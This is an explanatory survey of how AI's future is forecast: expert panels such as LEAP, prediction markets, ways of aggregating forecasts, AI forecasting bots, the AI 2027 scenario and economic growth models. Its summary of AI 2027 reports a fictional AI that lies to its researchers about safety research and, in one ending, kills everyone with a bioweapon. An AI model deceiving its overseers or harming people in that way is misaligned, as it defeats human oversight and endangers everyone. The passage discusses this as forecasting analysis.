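In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021), Thomas Savage and three colleagues propose that technical experts and experts on adoption and policy take turns contributing to a forecast, to make up for what engineers don't know about customers, regulators and enemies. For the drone questions, engineers might first estimate what a jammed drone could do by 2030. Procurement officials, military lawyers and former officers would then list what could delay or speed up its use, and the engineers would revise their estimates.

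In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who did not. That is promising, because experts' ranges are usually too narrow. But wider ranges are better only if they contain the right answer more often, and finding that out will take years.

Prediction markets let people bet on the answer instead. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 36 cents suggests a probability of about 36%. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the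 most consequential areas.

A good panel can sometimes beat a market. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared its forecasters with the market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races the day before the November 2026 election. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. Alaska was still undecided, but its result could not reverse the order. The company scored its own forecasters, and their lead was small. About two-fifths of it came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%.

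Markets are less useful for questions about 2040. Suppose everyone is sure that an event will happen by then, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 90 cents. A buyer would make 11% over 14 years, or less than 1% a year, so unless the exchange pays interest, nobody has much reason to push the price up towards $1. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains that markets cover only a small number of general-interest questions and that people game the resolution criteria.

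### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. It started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, and write down their reasons. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Topics have included robots and the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered others, including cybercrime and democratic backsliding.

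Surveying the same people again helps show whether the panel's answers changed because experts changed their minds or because different people responded. The organisers deliberately chose prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is a good guide to the advice governments are getting. Choosing experts this way is less clearly a good method of finding accurate forecasters, since the best-known experts in Tetlock's study tended to be the least reliable.

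An early result suggests that profession explains little of the disagreement between experts, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and that of people in industry for overrating it. When the organisers compared professions pair by pair on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists and economists, for example, gave much the same range of answers. People within each profession still disagreed a great deal. About half the total variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

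The panel's broadest question is how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists divide 100% probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7. They answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

| Effect by 2040 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8, "technology of the century", like electricity | 35% | 34% |
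| Level 9, "technology of the millennium", like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, "technology of the epoch", like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 8 or higher | 70% | 65.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much. On average, the experts and superforecasters now expect more of AI than they did nine months earlier. It will be hard to say in 2040 who was right, because the scale consists of comparisons, such as "like electricity", that are not tied to any measurement.

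The panel's question about AGI is more precise. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. If AGI does arrive this century, the experts give a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. That implies about a 60% chance overall by 2065, so on these forecasts AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

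The experts' short-term forecasts of AI's abilities have been much too low. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of only 15 problems. The experts' forecasts were also too low for FrontierMath, where the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and it reached 94% in September 2026. These are all test scores, so they don't show that the forecasts about society are too low as well.

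### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts give the chance of some event as 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 17.3% and the median is 10%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.115, which converts back to a probability of 10.3% (0.115 ÷ 1.115).

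The median and the geometric mean of the odds nearly agree here, but they behave very differently when one answer changes:

| Three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 40% | 17.3% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 2%, 10%, 95% | 35.7% | 10% | 26.0% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 1.9% |

The median is the safest choice when some people may have answered carelessly or misread the question, as in a large public survey. Its weakness is that it doesn't reflect how alarmed the most worried expert is, since she can raise her estimate from 40% to 95% without changing the median.

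The mean is right if one of the experts probably understands the problem and nobody can tell which. A planner who thinks each of the three is equally likely to be that expert should use 17.3%. The mean is also sensible when the event would be a disaster and a minority of well-informed people think it likely, because the other two methods can give their forecasts very little weight.

The geometric mean of odds suits a small group of careful forecasters who know the difference between 1% and 0.01%. Moving from one to the other is a large change of mind, and it shifts the geometric mean of odds substantially but barely changes the arithmetic mean. However, one person who enters 0.01% without much thought can also lower the result a lot, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero.

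Every method of averaging forecasts is sometimes too cautious. If three analysts start at 50% and each finds a different, unrelated piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, their average is 70%. But each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all three would have odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance. If the three had all read the same report instead, 70% would be the right answer. AI experts mostly read the same papers and test results, so there is seldom a good reason to push their combined forecast far beyond the average.

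LEAP reports medians for most questions but means where the answers must add up to 100%, because medians often don't. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey also comes from averaging. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average passed 50%.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer many forecasting questions about as well as the best people. Metaculus tests this by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions and hiding the humans' answers from the bots. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

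In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored −20, which means that the professionals had typically put about 22% more probability on what happened, such as 61% instead of 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is like that between 50.1% and 50%, and is far too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, scoring −12, because the weak bots pulled the combined forecast away from the good bots' forecasts.

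Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) credits the models' speed more than their judgement, since a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. He has an interest because he works with the company that built the bot, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

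The other main test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, has caused more argument. In early 2026 LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on it. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033, and the institute described the superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary left out their reservations. Many had predicted an early date but argued that beating the score would mean little. They noted that the human score dated from 2024, that many questions concerned weather, sport or finance, where fast access to data helps, and that with new AI systems arriving every two weeks, one would eventually win by luck. Readers could easily mistake their forecast of when AI would pass a particular score for a forecast of when it would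 be better than them at forecasting.

By July, it was beginning to seem that AI would match superforecasters even before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and that the comparison became less reliable with time. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026.

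Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, but in 2024 they had worked largely alone and with little chance to update. The company also suspected that the AI systems were copying the current market prices, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. One model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested that suspicion on more than 400,000 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for running so many tests. On the benchmark's scale, someone who always says 50% scores 50 and someone who repeats the price scores 70.9. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly. The superforecasters had also seen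 the prices. They scored 4.7 points more than a copier would, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more. These two came closest to showing that they had added information to the price. Good Judgment's complaint about copying is therefore a fair criticism of most of the AI systems, but it gives no reason to rank the superforecasters above the best one.

Nearly all these questions resolve within months. Questions about AI's effect on war in 2030 take longer to resolve, and are often conditional on an event such as a war starting or a government passing a law. Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well AI's skill carries over to conditional forecasts. A ministry can already have an AI system look up base rates for hundreds of draft questions in an afternoon, at a fraction of what a team of superforecasters would cost. But the system has no more of a track record than most of the experts at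 forecasting as far ahead as 2040.

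## Writing a scenario and checking it against events

Writing a scenario requires putting events in order and giving each one a cause. A set of separate probabilities doesn't show how events would affect one another. A panel might give a 30% chance that AI automates most AI research by 2030, a 25% chance that a foreign government steals a leading American model, and a 15% chance that Washington takes control of an AI company. From these numbers, a minister can't tell whether the theft would make the takeover more likely, which would come first, or what she would have to decide in between.

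Written causes are also easier to dispute than a bare probability such as 25%. If the story has a spy copying the model from a poorly guarded data centre, a security specialist can explain why that would or wouldn't work. The minister can stop reading at the theft and work out what she would do next, even if she thinks a theft unlikely. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way, and point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

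### Several contrasting futures

Herman Kahn made the scenario a planning tool at RAND in the 1950s, when he wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Shell later made the method famous in business. In the early 1970s its planners asked managers to think through a future in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices, as they did in 1973.

The usual procedure starts from a decision. Take a city that has to decide whether to build a vocational college, to open in 2031. Its planners list what could affect demand for courses and set aside whatever is nearly certain, such as the number of local teenagers, who have already been born. From the rest they pick the two uncertainties that matter most. Here these might be how much office work AI takes over and how soon robots can do skilled manual work. Two outcomes for each give four futures:

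| | Robots stay clumsy | Robots learn the trades |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists office workers | Demand stays much as it is today | Fewer people train as electricians, more for office jobs |
| AI replaces many office workers | Adults leaving office jobs fill the workshops | Few careers are worth a two-year course |

The planners then write a page or two on how each future came about and test their plan against all four. A building full of fixed workshops would be ideal in the bottom-left future and mostly empty in the bottom-right one, while a plainer building with movable walls would be tolerable in any of them. They can work this out without estimating any probabilities. But the method gives them no reason to treat the four futures as equally likely, and it leaves out anything beyond the two uncertainties they chose, such as a new college opening in the next town.

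*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, applies the method to AI. Its two uncertainties are the speed of AI progress and how far a few developers control the most advanced systems, although CFG says neither is precisely defined. In its "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, American investment stalls, and Europe gains ground with smaller, cheaper models. In reality, the length of the software tasks AI could manage was doubling about every four months in early 2026. At most one of several contrasting futures can happen, so one failed scenario does not discredit the set. A set is therefore safer to plan with than a single scenario, but its accuracy is harder to judge.

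### One detailed path

The other procedure is to write one future in as much detail as possible, as Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors did in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked themselves "what would happen next", wrote the following period, and continued this way until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing one ending, the team wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. One of the five, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

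The plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds systems that help it build better systems, which help even more. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives each stage a multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI's help than without it:

| Stage | Research multiplier |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
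| Superhuman remote worker | 100 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain does about two years' research in a month, so nearly all of these stages fit into 2027. China steals the company's best model, and the US government builds closer ties with the company. Researchers then discover that the AI has been lying to them about safety research. With China only months behind, OpenBrain has to choose between slowing down and continuing to race. If it races, the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. If it slows down, researchers make the AI safe, but a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up controlling it.

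The story connects events that separate forecasts would have treated independently. The theft shortens America's lead, and the short lead makes OpenBrain less willing to pause when it finds evidence of lying. A reader who thinks good security would prevent the theft therefore also has reason to doubt that the company would feel so much pressure to race.

### The disagreement over dates

The team published a forecast of when the first stage, a superhuman coder, would arrive. Under their demanding definition, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent writing code 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The median date was 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast. The story gives precise months, but the models behind them are much less precise. According to the AI Futures Project's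 *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of Lifland's models gave a median of 2027 in April 2025 and 2029 after an update in May, with an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2052.

The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the forecast and disagreed with the result. Its median was 2033. As Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, explains, the two groups largely agreed on when AI would match the best people at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They disagreed about how long it would then take to get from passing a test to doing the job:

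| What would remain after passing the test | *AI 2027* team | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Making large changes to large programs | 3 months | 11 months |
| Working without automatic feedback | 4.5 months | 18.3 months |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Other gaps | 4.3 months | 14.7 months |

If these stages followed one another, they would take about a year and a half on the first team's figures and nearly five years on FutureSearch's. The biggest disagreement was over feedback. Developers can train a model on short programming tasks because software can check each answer. Schwarz argues that if a project takes people six months and cannot be checked automatically, making the training data may also take about six months. METR's finding that AI still does less well on work that cannot be checked automatically gives this objection some support, although models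 are improving at such work. FutureSearch added about another year for causes outside the models, such as government intervention or a war over Taiwan.

### Grading the story

Because the scenario contains dates and numbers, readers could start checking it within months. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September. The scenario predicted that AI would score 65% on a test of simple computer use by August. On a revised version of the test, one model reached about 62% at the end of September and another system reached 70% in early October.

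A reader replied that a forecast for August was only four months ahead when the story came out, so an event that arrived a month late took about 25% longer than predicted. Describing the same delay as "only a few weeks late" makes the forecast sound much more impressive. If events that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, were late by the same proportion, they would happen in June 2027.

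In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own 2025 predictions by how fast each measure had changed compared with the scenario, rather than by how late each prediction was. A measure that changed half as fast as in the scenario scored 50%. The overall score was about 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have raised it to 75%, but seven were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want that subject to dominate.

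| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The measure that matters most to the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research, had the lowest score, 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that this score makes progress look slower than it was. He and Lifland had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had first thought. That help had since grown at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point, and by the end of 2025 it had reached about the level the story assumed for April. Nobody can observe this speed-up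 directly, so both figures are educated guesses.

At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places two years ahead would take 24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months, so one predicted for April 2027 would happen in May 2028. The progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

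This arithmetic assumes that the story is right about everything except its speed. The predictions for 2025 could hardly test that, because they cover the period before AI takes over its own development in the story. As Second Thoughts observes, people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect slower, messier change make much the same predictions for the time before very powerful AI exists. The accuracy of the 2025 predictions is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop will work as the story describes.

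The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. Some of the increase from the earlier grade may have come from dropping the mid-2025 test scores, one of which had been far behind the scenario. Company revenue had risen above the scenario's forecast. Contrary to the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", China had not merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power a national priority. The biggest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would worry about AI.

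### How the authors changed their dates

By January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved towards FutureSearch's view. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Both then moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 for an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. One reason for the change was that AI's time horizon was doubling every four months, instead of every five and a half as they had assumed.

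FutureSearch also moved its forecast, from 2032 to 2031, partly because some of the story seemed to be coming true. In the scenario, an AI that learns to program also becomes a good hacker. This closely matches Anthropic's report in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch also compares the scenario's firing of "AI safety sympathizers" inside OpenBrain with the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic after it refused some of the military's terms. This match is much looser, since the Pentagon's target was a whole company. A long story contains hundreds of details, and a reader who looks for parallels after the fact will find some. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details were right.

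*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways of estimating when coding would be automated. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from the old method, which is based on time horizons, and this made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

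The largest change came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the authors to conclude that the story's central mechanism had started early. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

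In the update, all six authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of that year. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2028.

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's finding and then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives several reasons to doubt the conclusion:

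- Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would speed up progress whether or not AI did any of the work.
- Some calculations of AI's contribution relied on informal polls, in which staff used emoji to report working up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli works out that a company whose researchers really were seven times faster would rather fire 98% of them than lose its best AI. OpenAI's researchers, asked what they would give up for the latest models, gave answers that imply they were only about 1.3 times faster.
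- AI that automates AI research may still lack the data to master other kinds of work, and METR did not study that step.

The third objection is the most important for anyone forecasting effects on society. The first two concern the size of the speed-up, which outsiders can't yet determine. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's report gives a forecaster good reason to move her dates earlier, but not to treat 2027 as settled.

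The authors' dates moved later throughout 2025. Then, within a year, they moved earlier by about a year and a half in one update and by more than a year in another. A reader who had treated these dates as firm would have had to change plans repeatedly.

### Two earlier attempts

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of an earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote alone in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It described the next five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that it got many things wrong but foresaw models that reason step by step, gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

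That is an impressive list for 2021, but it is weak evidence for *AI 2027*. Readers know the 2021 essay because it did well, and nobody has graded all the similar essays from that year. Kokotajlo's task was also easier then, because he mostly had to judge which existing trends would continue, and people inside AI companies already expected many of them to. *AI 2027* also extends existing trends for its first two years, but then it describes machines improving themselves, for which there is no past trend.

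Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a 165-page essay that is more an argument than a story. He extends trends in computing power and algorithms to forecast AGI by 2027. He also expects trillion-dollar computing centres, a race between the United States and China, and, by 2027 or 2028, a formal US government project to build AGI.

*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) leaves most of Aschenbrenner's boldest claims open because their deadlines have not passed. When the scorecard appeared, AI was good at programming, but nobody had shown it doing research from start to finish without people, and there was no government project. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. He expected freely downloadable models to fade, but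 the best Chinese ones are only some months behind the leading models.

Aschenbrenner's errors resemble those in *AI 2027*. Like many older forecasts, both were more accurate about what the technology would be able to do than about how people would respond to it. Both also expected a more determined Chinese effort than anyone has seen so far.

### Why detail is persuasive

Ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all happening. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail, because a story with causes and characters is easier to imagine than a bare claim. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who cared deeply about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than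 a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Critics can underestimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the chances of its steps as if they were independent. In a good scenario, earlier events cause later ones. If the ten steps always happened or failed together, the chance of all ten would be 90%, not 35%. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given everything before it, and in *AI 2027* many of those probabilities depend on whether AI can take over AI research.

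Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that if a writer always gives each step its most likely duration, the whole story will probably be too fast, because a step can overrun by years but can't take less than zero time. For example, five steps in a row might each have a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. A writer who allows three months for each step finishes in 15. But the average step takes 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.7 months, so the average total is 28.5 months, and the chance of finishing in 15 is only 3%.

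Choosing the most likely event every time also produces an unrealistic scenario. One reader compared it to an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely image is entirely black, but almost every image produced this way is close to half white. Likewise, a scenario made only of the most likely events lacks the surprises that always occur in the real world.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had partly allowed for this. They thought no particular breakthrough was likely by a given month but expected some to come, so they included a few of the more likely ones. They wanted the scenario to be plausible as a whole, as well as at each step. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a specific story is less likely to be true than a vague one but more useful to think with, even when it is unlikely.

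On this view, a scenario is one sample from many possible futures, like a hand of cards. Any particular hand is extremely improbable, but seeing one still teaches a beginner what a hand is like. That is a good answer to anyone who rejects a scenario just because its details are unlikely, but it doesn't help a reader who has seen only one hand and can't tell whether four aces are normal. The authors tried to reduce this problem by writing two endings and offering prizes for rival scenarios. A planner can reduce it further by also reading a scenario in which events move more slowly.

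### Playing a scenario through

Officials can also act out a scenario instead of reading it, as in RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises. In exercises of this kind, players typically play ministers, company heads or a foreign government. An organiser describes a crisis, the players argue and decide what to do within a time limit, and the organiser tells them what happens next.

An exercise based on the theft in *AI 2027* could begin with the players learning that a foreign government has copied the leading American model and that the company wants to keep training its successor. If someone proposes ordering the company to stop, the players may find that none of them knows who has the legal power to give that order, or how to check that the company has obeyed. This is worth discovering however unlikely the theft is, and lawyers can start working on it right away.

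An exercise can't show how likely the crisis is. If eight groups out of ten choose to race China, that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that a real government would. The players know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and the organiser has decided in advance how capable the AI is and how close China is to catching up. If an exercise assumes rapid progress in AI, its results aren't evidence that progress will be rapid.

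Organisers can learn more by changing one fact and playing again. They might put China two years behind instead of a few months, or let the officials hear of the danger three years earlier. If the players still race with the longer lead, the short lead probably did not drive their decision. If they pause, the size of the lead matters a great deal, and a ministry has a reason to pay for better estimates of it.

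## Forecasting the effects on growth, jobs and inequality

Forecasts of what AI will do to the economy range from an unnoticeable effect to world output doubling every two or three years. Haskel and Corrado cite published estimates for the next decade that put the boost to yearly labour productivity growth anywhere from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points, almost a thirtyfold difference. Much of that difference comes from a few assumptions that readers can check.

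### How a model turns assumptions into a number

The lowest of these estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* treats the economy as a collection of tasks and estimates how much AI lowers their cost. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which cheaper tasks raise productivity across the economy by the percentage saving multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by a tenth, productivity would rise by 0.5%. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital used cannot explain.

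Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split Acemoglu's calculation into four numbers and then put in their own:

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth paying for | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the task's cost | 57% | 57% |
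| Productivity gain over ten years (the product) | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel use the same method and get 0.68 points a year. Their estimate is almost ten times as large because they roughly triple his figure for the share of tasks exposed to AI, double the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate, and raise the labor cost savings on automated tasks by half.

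Aghion and Bunel's first change, from Acemoglu's 19.9% to 60%, is debatable. The 19.9% comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up substantially, while the 60% comes from a study of which human abilities AI can supply. The 60% is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Their second change is easier to defend. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision based on the price of AI at the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years.

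The third number is the most out of date in both versions. It is an average from experiments in which early AI assistants raised the output of customer-service staff, analysts and programmers by 14% to 56%. AI agents can now finish many tasks alone. If they saved 90% of the labour cost and nothing else changed, Aghion and Bunel's figure would rise to about 15% over ten years, or 1.5 percentage points a year.

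The formula also has a ceiling of 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year, which it would reach if AI did every task in the economy at no cost. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the formula covers only cheaper production of things the economy already makes. The formula therefore can't show that growth of 30% a year is impossible, because its assumptions already exclude such growth.

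Aghion and Bunel also checked their estimate against earlier technologies. If AI did as much for productivity as electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it matched the American computer boom around 2000, it would add 0.8. In both cases the extra growth ended once most firms had adopted the technology. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, models how gains in one industry affect others and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. Most of the careful estimates for the next decade fall below 1.5 points a year, provided that AI does not speed up research.

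### When AI also does the research

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, so this would be an enormous change. The argument that explosive growth could happen relies on two feedback loops.

A country that doubles its machines today doesn't double its output, because it still has the same number of workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, the country could build more of them too, and each round of investment would pay for a larger one. Reviewing the theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without faster research. Labour's share of income would fall sharply, but wages could rise or fall because total income would be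 growing rapidly.

The other loop runs through research. Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double their own productivity. The next doubling needs one and a half times as much work, because they have already found the easy ideas. But they now work twice as fast, so it takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. The one after that takes just under seven. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but growth would be explosive until then. If each doubling instead needed two and a half times as much work as the last, the second would take 15 months, and progress would slow down.

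Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out this condition for an economy with many kinds of research. Growth explodes if the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors.

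The result depends on how well research can be divided. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, but some steps have to wait for others, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out. If twice as many AI researchers got through the work only 1.4 times as fast, the second doubling in the example would take 13 months instead of nine, and there would be no explosion. Epoch AI still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion, but not for the usual reasons.

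Many economists doubt explosive growth because of what they call weak links. Producing almost anything takes many steps, and an abundance of one step does little to make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below one when tasks need each other. Suppose it is 0.5 and AI makes unlimited amounts of some tasks while the others stay as they are. If s is the share of tasks that AI has taken over, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level:

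| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Output would rise further if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. But most of the gain still comes when only a few tasks are left.

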